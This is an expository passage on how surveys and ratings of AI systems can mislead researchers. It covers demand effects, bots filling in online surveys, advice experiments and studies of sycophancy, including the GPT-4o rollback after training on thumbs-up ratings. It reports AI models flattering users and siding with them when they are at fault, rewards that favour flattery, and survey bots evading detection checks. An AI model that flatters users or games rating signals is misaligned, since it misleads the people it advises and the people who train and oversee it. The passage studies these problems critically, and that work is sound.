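A rating taken straight after a first session may reflect novelty. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and rated their relationship with it. They were enthusiastic at first, but with each conversation they rated the chatbot less likable and the relationship less intimate. Repeated surveys would detect such a decline, but people tire of them, and those who dislike the system may be the first to stop answering.

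Researchers often measure an attitude before and after people use an AI system to find out whether using it changed the attitude. The first survey has to come before anything that could affect the answers. Farach and colleagues ran a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. One group worked in pairs with an AI assistant under a strict procedure, then had training that encouraged them to see AI as a "thought partner". The other group worked in pairs however they liked, then had ordinary software training. Both groups first rated their beliefs about AI after the pair work, then again at the end.

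On items about exploring and experimenting with AI, the "thought partner" group's score rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, while the other group's fell by 0.02. The researchers concluded that the rise was probably a recovery rather than an effect of the training, because the "thought partner" group had started lower and the difference was no longer significant once they adjusted for this. The group had probably started lower because the procedure had frustrated them, as many pairs had been unable to meet online to follow it. A survey before the pair work could have shown how far beliefs had fallen. One group also took part in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so tiredness may have affected the results.

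A before-and-after study also needs a comparison group. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) asked 403 Americans how far they agreed with a controversial statement, such as that social media makes people stupid. The participants all then debated a chatbot that argued against their view. When they answered again, their attitudes had moved substantially. Some of this movement may have been chance, since people whose first answer was more extreme than usual tend to give a more moderate one the second time. A comparison group that discussed something else would have helped separate this effect from persuasion.

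Changes are also noisier than the scores they come from. If two surveys each have a reliability of 0.8, vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

Researchers need far more accurate surveys to identify which students gained the most trust in the tutor than to estimate the average gain.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

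Another drawback of asking the same question twice is that it reveals what the study is about. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue against their opinion, and is then asked for that opinion again, can easily guess that the researchers are looking for a change. Some people will report one to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect.

The trained group at Gap was taught to see AI as a thought partner and then surveyed on whether they did, so they may have answered to please the researchers. On those items, the trained group rose by 0.24 points and the other group by 0.08, a difference that was not significant. Any effect of wanting to please the researchers therefore seems to have been small.

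The usual remedy is to hide the comparison from participants. Liu and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from an American company and others that it came from a Chinese one, though all of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person saw only one label, so few would have guessed that the study was comparing labels. The label had no detectable effect on how far attitudes moved. This design requires more participants, and the study needed at least 394 for its most demanding test. It also involved misleading people about who had made the chatbot. Researchers have to justify such deception to an ethics committee, and it may make participants more suspicious in later studies.

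### Politeness to the machine that asks

People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks them about it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people treat computers the same way. Students took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some rated the teaching on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. The average rating on a nine-point scale was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Each group had only ten students.

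Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average score was 5.7 on both machines. The study was large enough to rule out an effect close to the original size, though it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers when sociable computers were new, but no longer are. Alternatively, participants may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite to both.

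The result may not apply to an AI tutor, because the experiment's computer never called itself "I" or used the student's name, while a chatbot does both and may have spent an hour encouraging the student. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people should still respond socially to chatbots because these are newer and give stronger social cues, but this is a prediction, not a test of politeness in surveys. A cautious researcher would have someone other than the tutor ask for the rating, on a separate page. But fewer students will answer if they have to open another page, and those who do may have stronger opinions than the rest.

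### Wanting to look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. It differs from politeness because the person is protecting their own image rather than being considerate to the machine. A student may report more distrust of an AI tutor than they feel if they think serious students should be critical, or more trust if their school has just paid for it.

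People seem to soften direct ratings. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer talked to people who had just used a chatbot and asked them for a rating. Many gave a perfect 5. When a program derived ratings from what the same people had said in the interview, the results were more spread out and included many 1s and 2s. The researchers conclude that interviews are better at finding out what users really think. That may be right, but the program may also have rated too harshly, since a complaint can sound worse in a transcript than the speaker meant it to. The comparison also can't show whether people gave high ratings to look good, to be polite, or because they use the scale generously.

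Anonymity is the standard remedy, but it has a serious drawback in research on AI, because a researcher who doesn't know which student gave which answers can't match the answers to the record of what that student did. Linking the two with a random code instead of a name is a reasonable compromise, if students believe that nobody will trace the code to them.

### Answers written by AI

All these remedies depend on a person answering the survey. Westwood's program fills in online surveys automatically. It sticks to an invented age, income and education, keeps track of its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers include to catch careless respondents. In the chatbot debate study, about 98 percent of people passed each of two simple checks, so passing such a check is no longer evidence of being human.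 Westwood's program could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it, so demand effects can occur even when no person is answering.

To estimate how often AI agents answer online surveys, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well, including one that hid instructions in transparent text that a program would read and a person wouldn't see, and another that checked for unnatural typing. Only 2.4 percent of the people surveyed in person failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of these failures may have come from people who pasted in text.

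Responses that fail a test can change a survey's result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed responses that failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported on a study that found little sign of chatbots so far. Both research teams include employees of Prolific, which has an interest in the answer. However, Zhang and colleagues found a low failure rate on Prolific, which supports the teams' conclusions for that platform.

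People who get AI to help with some of their answers are harder to detect. In surveys of 250 people, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of AI assistance in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 percent of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though copying a question doesn't prove that someone gave it to a chatbot. AI assistance probably affects rating scales less than written answers, because ticking a box is quicker than asking for help.

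Xu and Malkin tried measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These reduced the use of AI but didn't necessarily improve the data, perhaps because people who wanted to save effort with a chatbot found another way to save it. Detection tests have to stay secret and keep changing. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance got past all four that it was built to evade, although running it cost $6.23 on a survey that paid $1. Stricter screening also removes some honest people. Surveying students in person avoids most of these problems, but it is slow and limits the study to people who can attend.

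### What ratings can add to behaviour

Scharowski and colleagues point out that studies which record only reliance don't measure trust, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A good survey can also show what an attitude is directed at when the behaviour would be the same either way. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed a mistake and an AI system caught it. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule, so whether people accepted it would not have shown whom they trusted. Their ratings showed that the mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but correcting it did not detectably raise trust in the AI system.

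Irons and colleagues also measured trust in an AI tool separately from trust in the material people used to check its answers. Participants checked facts that the tool had extracted from articles, using either an AI-written explanation of each answer or the full article. Those who saw the explanations trusted the tool more, with an average rating of 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1. Both groups rated their trust in the checking material at 5.7 on average, so the explanations seem to have raised trust in the tool without being trusted more than the articles. A designer who saw only that people accepted more answers might have concluded that they found the explanations especially convincing.

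A survey can also detect an attitude that doesn't show in people's behaviour at the time. Before the debate in Liu and colleagues' study, participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese had less trust in its good intentions and honesty, but no less in its competence. During the debate, they conceded points and argued back about as much as the others did, so a researcher who had only the transcripts could have concluded that the chatbot's supposed nationality made no difference.

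## How ratings of AI compare with behaviour and later outcomes

Even an accurate measure of trust in an AI system doesn't show whether people act on what it tells them, or whether they are better off if they do. A student can rate their trust in an AI tutor 6 out of 7 and then ignore its advice, or follow the advice and fail the exam. People can also sincerely misjudge the benefit, as the developers in METR's study did when they thought AI had sped them up but it had slowed them down.

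A mismatch between ratings and behaviour counts against the ratings only if the rated quality ought to change that behaviour. Designing a study that meets this condition is harder than it sounds.

### A donation experiment

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of advice with a decision about real money. The researchers recruited 600 people online and kept 572 after exclusions, mostly for technical faults or lack of a chat partner. About 150 acted as advisers. The other 423 entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out any winner's decision, so a generous answer could cost people money.

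The researchers randomly assigned people to decide after a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, after a chat with another participant, or without advice. They told participants truthfully what kind of adviser they had. People with an adviser named a provisional sum before the chat and later rated the adviser and the advice. The ratings in the table are averages on seven-point scales. "Sycophancy" here means how much people felt the adviser had agreed with their first idea and reassured them about it.

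| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Trustworthiness | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Sycophancy | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

The AI's lead in the ratings was large. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.98 for rationality and 0.92 for trustworthiness. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a higher trust rating than one from the human group about 74 percent of the time. People also found the AI's advice more convincing (d = 0.91) and higher in quality (d = 0.89).

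Donations did not differ significantly between any two groups, and neither did people's confidence in their decisions. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People advised by the AI gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser, and the test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 5.2 times as likely if AI and human advice led to equal donations as if they did not, but only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice and no advice led to equal donations as if they did not. A factor of 2.4 is weak evidence, so the claim in the paper's full title that neither kind of advice changes behaviour is slightly too strong.

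### Why equal donations don't discredit the ratings

People rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing, but they gave no more and no less than anyone else. Equal donations were likely whether or not the ratings reflected real trust, because the two kinds of adviser recommended nearly the same thing. When they named a sum, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the human advisers suggested £35.9, so someone who trusted the AI completely would have given about as much as someone who trusted a human adviser completely.

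The AI named a sum in 64 percent of chats, and human advisers did so in 33 percent. On average, both suggested well above what people gave. If people had simply adopted the sums they heard, the AI group might have given more than the others. This is only weak evidence against a strong influence, because advisers may have named sums mainly to people already planning to give about that much.

Much of the advice also seems to have reflected the views of the person receiving it. When the researchers asked the AI to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it suggested giving far less, and Maier and colleagues think this was because it accommodated the user's point of view. They classified the transcripts and found that 87 percent of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing or planning, compared with 47 percent of the human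 advisers. If an adviser endorses the sum a person already has in mind, the person will donate the same amount whether they follow the advice or ignore it.

People may also have had good reasons for their ratings that were unrelated to the amount they donated. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for human advisers. It was also more likely to share facts about the charity and much more likely to justify its recommendation. A person can find this useful and still give what they had planned to give. There was also no correct amount to donate, so the experiment can't show whether anyone decided well.

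When asked how much the advice had changed their mind, people advised by the AI reported slightly more influence than people advised by a human (d = 0.27). The researchers found no matching difference in final donations, even after adjusting for the sums people named before the chat. The reports could still be accurate, because the average would hardly change if some people raised their donation and others cut it. Only 64 percent of people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human. When the researchers excluded those who doubted it, the difference in reported influence was no longer significant, but the large differences in trust and rationality remained.

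Researchers could test the trust ratings better by having both kinds of adviser suggest £20 to some people and £60 to others, chosen at random, and then checking whether the people advised by the AI moved further towards the sum they heard. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues instead varied how well an AI system justified its moral recommendations. People seldom adopted the badly justified ones, so they do not follow whatever a chatbot tells them.

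### Trust and reliance

How much students trust a source may not predict how much they use it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while they compared explanations of electrical engineering, some written by people and some by an AI system. The students said they trusted teaching assistants, who know where learners get stuck, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI systems but used them heavily, because nobody would judge them for it. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

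Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy and how embarrassing it is to ask. The interviews show that students' trust in a source can differ from their reliance on it, and that students can give a sensible reason for this. But eight volunteers can't show how common the difference is, and the researchers asked students about their habits instead of observing them.

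A student can rate an AI tutor as less reliable than a teaching assistant and still sensibly use the tutor more often. Suppose the student thinks that the assistant's explanations are right 95 percent of the time and the tutor's 80 percent, and that a right explanation saves an hour. Asking the assistant then saves 57 minutes on average, and asking the tutor saves 48. If the student would give up 15 minutes to avoid the embarrassment of asking a person, the benefit of asking the assistant falls to 42 minutes, which makes the tutor the better choice.

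If a company made the tutor more accurate, the student might trust it more but use it just as often. If teaching assistants became easier to approach, the student might use the tutor less even though their opinion of it hadn't changed.

### Following advice, and feeling better

People in the donation experiment decided within minutes, but advice about a career or a relationship takes longer to act on. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss their hobbies. About 95 percent answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

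Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group, where nobody had told the chatbot to give advice. Some people may have already intended to do what the chatbot suggested, and some may have said yes because it seemed the polite or expected answer. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe whether people followed the advice and that people may have misremembered what they did.

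Right after the conversation, people rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, and said whether they intended to follow it. Their intention strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice, and their surprise rating weakly predicted it. The other ratings, including how valuable they thought the advice was, did not detectably predict it.

People are presumably more likely to intend to follow advice they think is good, so the perceived value of advice still matters. An analysis that includes both ratings will attribute its effect to intention. In a survey, answers to "Will you try this?" probably predict behaviour better than answers to "Was this helpful?", but this is uncertain because the same person reported both the intention and the later behaviour. Someone who remembers saying they would exercise more may be reluctant to admit that they didn't.

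The study also tested whether the advice helped people. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, as might be expected after 20 minutes of thinking about a problem. The difference had disappeared by the second survey. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show how either kind of conversation compares with none.

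The second survey also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who reported following it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it is not good evidence that AI advice on personal problems works. In both groups, general well-being also rose more among people who reported following the advice. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or some may have reported both because they thought the study expected it.

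### When flattery earns higher ratings

In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who felt that their adviser agreed with them more tended to rate the adviser as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how a chatbot taking people's side affects their judgment as well as their ratings.

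The researchers first measured how often AI models side with a user whom other people judge to be at fault. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments that followed, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to affirm the person's conduct and another to disapprove of it. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality,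 trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again.

Ratings were therefore higher for the style of advice that made people less willing to repair a relationship. It is less clear whether the advice was bad. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat everyone's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have rated this chatbot poorly because it was unfair to them. There was also no neutral version, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in ratings came from liking flattery and how much from disliking harshness.

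The other two experiments partly address this objection. About 1,600 people imagined themselves in disputes from the Reddit forum, where the community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Again, people who read a reply that took their side rated it higher and felt more in the right. They also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who read the flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 75 percent of those who read the critical one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than ticking a box about apologising, although the other person was imaginary.

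In one of these experiments, researchers told some people that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, though an AI system had written all the replies. People who thought the reply came from an AI system trusted it less and rated it lower in quality. But the label had no detectable effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling users to be wary of an AI system may therefore lower its ratings without reducing its influence on them.

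Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A student who shows an AI tutor a flawed proof and is told the proof is nearly perfect may well also call the feedback honest. The rating is sincere, but it can't reflect an error the student doesn't know about.

### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Experiments like these use one conversation that the researchers arranged. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 real interactions with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model classified them by whether they risked "disempowering" the user in one of three ways:

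- **Beliefs:** the AI might lead the user to a false picture of reality, for instance by confirming that strangers are conspiring against them.
- **Values:** the user might adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, for instance by asking it to decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user might let the AI take a personal decision, for instance by sending a partner messages that it wrote word for word.

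The researchers measured risk because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next. Some conversations, however, contained signs that the harm had already happened. Some users wrote that they regretted sending the AI's message ("it wasn't me"). Others said the AI had opened their eyes to a conspiracy and described what they had done about it. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in each kind of conversation with the share across all rated conversations.

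| What was at stake | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Values | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The researchers did not ask the same person for a rating twice, so the data can't quite show that people enjoy such conversations at the time and regret them later. The low ratings in the right-hand column are also partly a result of the method. The language model often identified people as having acted against their values because they expressed regret, and people who have just complained to a chatbot are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

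The exception for beliefs shows that waiting before asking for a rating helps only if people have found out by then how the advice affected them. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, a person who has adopted a false belief doesn't know that something went wrong. They may be grateful to the AI that confirmed the belief, even after losing money or ending a relationship because of it.

Sharma and colleagues caution that each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it may have had nothing to do with the risky part. They also note that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and that the language model that classified the conversations sometimes made mistakes. In a summary of the study, Anthropic adds that people who give ratings may not be typical users and are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The pattern was similar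 across subject areas, so a higher share of personal topics probably doesn't explain it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, rather than a mistake. A person who dreads writing a difficult message may want what the AI provides, even after thinking it over. Still, the ratings suggest that people don't usually both notice these risks and dislike them. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, and it occurred in about one in 1,300.

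### Ratings as a training signal

Bias in ratings matters more when a company uses them to train the rated system than in a survey, where a researcher can limit the damage by interpreting them carefully. Developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Thumbs-up ratings can serve as a reward in a similar way.

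Training can turn a small difference in ratings into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 55 percent of flattering answers and 50 percent of candid ones. A system that learned only to choose the type of answer that gets more thumbs-up on average would flatter every time.

As in the inversion problem, more data would not help, because a liking for flattery that most users share does not average out.

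Real training combines many signals, so the result need not be this extreme. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot to disempower the user, for example by deciding a moral question for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers used the preference model to select the best answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the sets grew.

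The share of disempowering answers stayed roughly the same. The preference model neither rewarded these answers, as the thumbs-up data might suggest it would, nor discouraged them. The researchers also used one selection rule that always avoided disempowering answers and one that always chose them, and these moved the share in opposite directions. Less disempowering answers must therefore have been available, but the preference model did not consistently select them.

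The researchers warn that the language model grading the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes graded two similar answers differently for no apparent reason, or passed an answer just because it ended with a phrase such as "but you know best". Such errors could hide a real preference in either direction. The conversations were also artificial, so the test can't show how often the problem arises in normal use.

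### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began restoring an earlier version three days later. It had to withdraw the update partly because of how it had used ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In a passage in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said such ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said the changes had weakened its main reward signal's influence. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

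Ratings also helped the update pass its final checks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that OpenAI's automated tests did not detect the problem, and that the instructions for its human testers covered tone and style but not sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which some people get the new version and others the old one. A test of whether a model pleases users in the short term will not reveal the fault if the model has learned to do exactly that. The testers' vague unease was better evidence than the favourable ratings because it came from a different source.

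This account comes from the company that made the mistake, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check it. But it fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred the chatbot that took their side.

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust how ChatGPT behaves. Long-term satisfaction should be a better signal because people have had time to find out whether advice worked. It would still miss people who never learn that a belief they adopted was false. People can also report weeks later that advice made them feel better when it helped them no more than an ordinary chat, as the hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' study shows.

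According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often supplement ratings with training examples generated from written principles for how a model should behave, though human feedback is still central. Anthropic reported in its summary of their study that sycophancy had declined from one generation of models to the next but had not disappeared.

Reducing sycophancy may lower a model's ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from AI models with the most popular answers on Reddit, and preferred the models' advice. They also rated GPT-4o above its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 was rated lower because it flattered people less. But a company that judged the two by overall ratings would have had a reason to go back to GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model.

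In Maier and colleagues' experiment, 87 percent of AI advisers affirmed people's plans, so a model from 2026 can still be very agreeable. But this figure is not comparable with the 51 percent in the Reddit disputes, because it is often reasonable to approve of someone's plan to share a lottery prize with a charity.

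## Combining behaviour with self-report

A student's request for a proof and the student's explanation of that request are both things the student does. Students with different motives may do either one at different rates, so an observer can treat a statement as one more piece of behaviour, with its own likelihood:

P(motive | action, statement) ∝ P(motive) × P(action | motive) × P(statement | motive, action)

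The last term depends on the action as well as the motive because people often explain what they have just done. A student who has asked for a hint has little reason to add "I want to learn", while one who has asked for the whole solution may feel a need to justify the request.

Suppose that half of a tutor's students want to learn and half want to be finished. The learners ask for the full solution 30 percent of the time, and the others 80 percent. When a student asks for it, the probability that they want to learn falls from 50 to 27 percent:

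(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27

The student then says "I want to learn", as 90 percent of learners do after such a request. If only 10 percent of the other students say it, the probability rises to 77 percent:

(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

If 60 percent of them say it, the probability rises only to 36 percent:

(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6) = 0.36

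The students are equally honest in both cases, and the tutor has read the same words. If more than about 34 percent of the students who want to be finished say they want to learn, a student who says so is still more likely to want to be finished than to want to learn.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this approach to many kinds of feedback that people give robots. They treat each kind as a choice from a set of options, made according to the softmax rule. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they probably preferred that it stay still rather than do whatever it was about to do. The same reasoning applies to instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said "Stay still". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the method to ratings.

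Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying the likelihood of each, which is correct only if the pieces are independent given what the person wants. If a student accepts a hint and says "I want to learn", both just to look serious, multiplying the likelihoods counts much the same evidence twice.

### Experiments with actions and instructions

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested a joint model of this kind on the game with doors, keys and coloured gems. A human player and a robot work together to reach one of four gems, and the player may begin with a request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The model computes what a team heading for each gem would do, and a language model estimates how likely the player would be to phrase the request that way.

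Before anyone moved, the joint model assigned the true goal an average probability of 64 percent, compared with 25 percent (chance) for a model that did not use the request. The averages were 65 and 55 percent halfway through, and 99 and 98 percent by the end. Using the request made the inference much faster but hardly more accurate in the end, and speed is most of the benefit for an assistant that has to help early.

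*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that uses such a model to decide how to help. In a simulated household, for example, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant can infer from the number of plates how many of each the person wants. The table shows the average probability that each version of the assistant gave to the true goal.

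| Evidence | Gem game | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

The researchers wrote these problems themselves and deliberately varied how much the actions and the words revealed, so the benefit may not be the same size in ordinary conversations. The speakers also always wanted the assistant to understand them. That is a reasonable assumption when the task involves cutlery, but a student may have reasons to misstate a motive.

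### Estimating how often people say it

The worked example requires an estimate of how often students who want to be finished say that they want to learn. To get one, a researcher needs students whose motives are known from another source. The researcher could ask students about their plans in a confidential survey and then record what they tell the tutor. The researcher could also create the motives, for instance by paying some students for their marks on a later test and others for finishing quickly.

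Suppose 200 students say in confidence that they only want to be finished, and then ask the tutor for a full solution. If 60 of them tell the tutor that they want to learn, the estimated rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 36 percent. In the worked example, the probability that a student who claims to want to learn really does would be 58 percent at the low end of that interval and 48 percent at the high end. Even a fairly large study could therefore leave the tutor unable to tell which motive was more likely.

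*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) used a design that a researcher could adapt for this purpose. The study asked 1,485 people how they approach tasks. Some thought that an AI system would assess their answers, some thought that a person would, and the rest heard nothing about an assessment. At least four days later, 1,138 of them answered again for either an AI or a human assessor. People who moved from no assessment to an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical the second time. Others had the same kind of assessor both times, which shows how much answers change even when the assessor doesn't.

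The shift was modest. In the first round, the average score for analytical thinking was 5.85 out of 7 with an AI assessor and 5.60 with a human one. But nobody had told participants which traits the AI system would favour. In another study, people assumed that an AI system would value analysis over intuition, and this belief partly explained their answers. Students may similarly guess which answers an AI tutor will favour before it has rewarded anyone for giving them.

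### When people tailor their behaviour

Even an accurate estimate can go out of date. A tutor might correctly estimate that 10 percent of the students who want to be finished say "I want to learn", and start giving better answers to anyone who says it. Students notice, and the rate rises to 60 percent. The tutor still calculates a 77 percent probability that a student who uses the phrase wants to learn, but the correct figure is now 36 percent. If the rate reached 90 percent, the phrase would carry no information, because students who want to be finished would say it as often as students who want to learn.

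People can also act strategically when they know a system is learning from their behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a music player. They told some people that the system learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group pressed the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average and the second group 6.4 times, although the player worked identically for both. People who expected personal recommendations also pressed the buttons more often than people who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour to recommendation systems in daily life, and some said they ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

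These listeners were mostly trying to help the system serve them better. Because the listeners used "likes" to communicate with the system, an observer who knew what they believed about it could have learned more from those "likes". The likelihoods therefore have to account for what a person thinks the observer will do with the evidence, and a designer has to estimate them again whenever the system changes. Removing the reward for a particular answer also helps. For example, few students will claim to love learning if they can all get a good explanation without saying so.

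### Clarifying questions and delayed follow-up

According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), systems that infer goals from actions and instructions use only the information they have already received. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), for example, describes a robot that uses a language model for inverse planning from a person's actions and messages so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assistants should also learn to ask questions, as people do when they are confused.

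Jeon and colleagues' rule is to ask the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most, after allowing for the person's time. In the tasks they tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, but asking people to compare two options was better later.

The tutor could ask the student in the worked example, "Do you want to learn from this?" Suppose students answer at the same rates as before. If 10 percent of students without a motive to learn say yes, a yes would raise the probability that this student has that motive from 27 to 77 percent, and a no would lower it to 4 percent. If 60 percent of them say yes, a yes would raise it only to 36 percent, and a no would lower it to 9 percent. In that second case, the student is more likely to want to be finished whichever answer they give. A tutor that simply acts on the more likely motive would send the same reply either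 way, so the question would waste the student's time.

A good question for an AI tutor to ask a student is "Would you like each step explained, or just the proof?" Both answers are respectable, and a student who misstates their preference gets a reply they didn't want. Students therefore have a reason to be truthful, unless a teacher can see the answer or the tutor uses it to withhold help. The answer may not reveal why the student wants the proof, but the tutor often only needs to know which reply would help.

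The tutor can also follow up a few days later. Suppose that 60 percent of learners try a similar problem without help within a week, compared with 15 percent of the others. If the student does so, a probability of 36 percent rises to 69:

(0.36 × 0.60) / (0.36 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.15) ≈ 0.69

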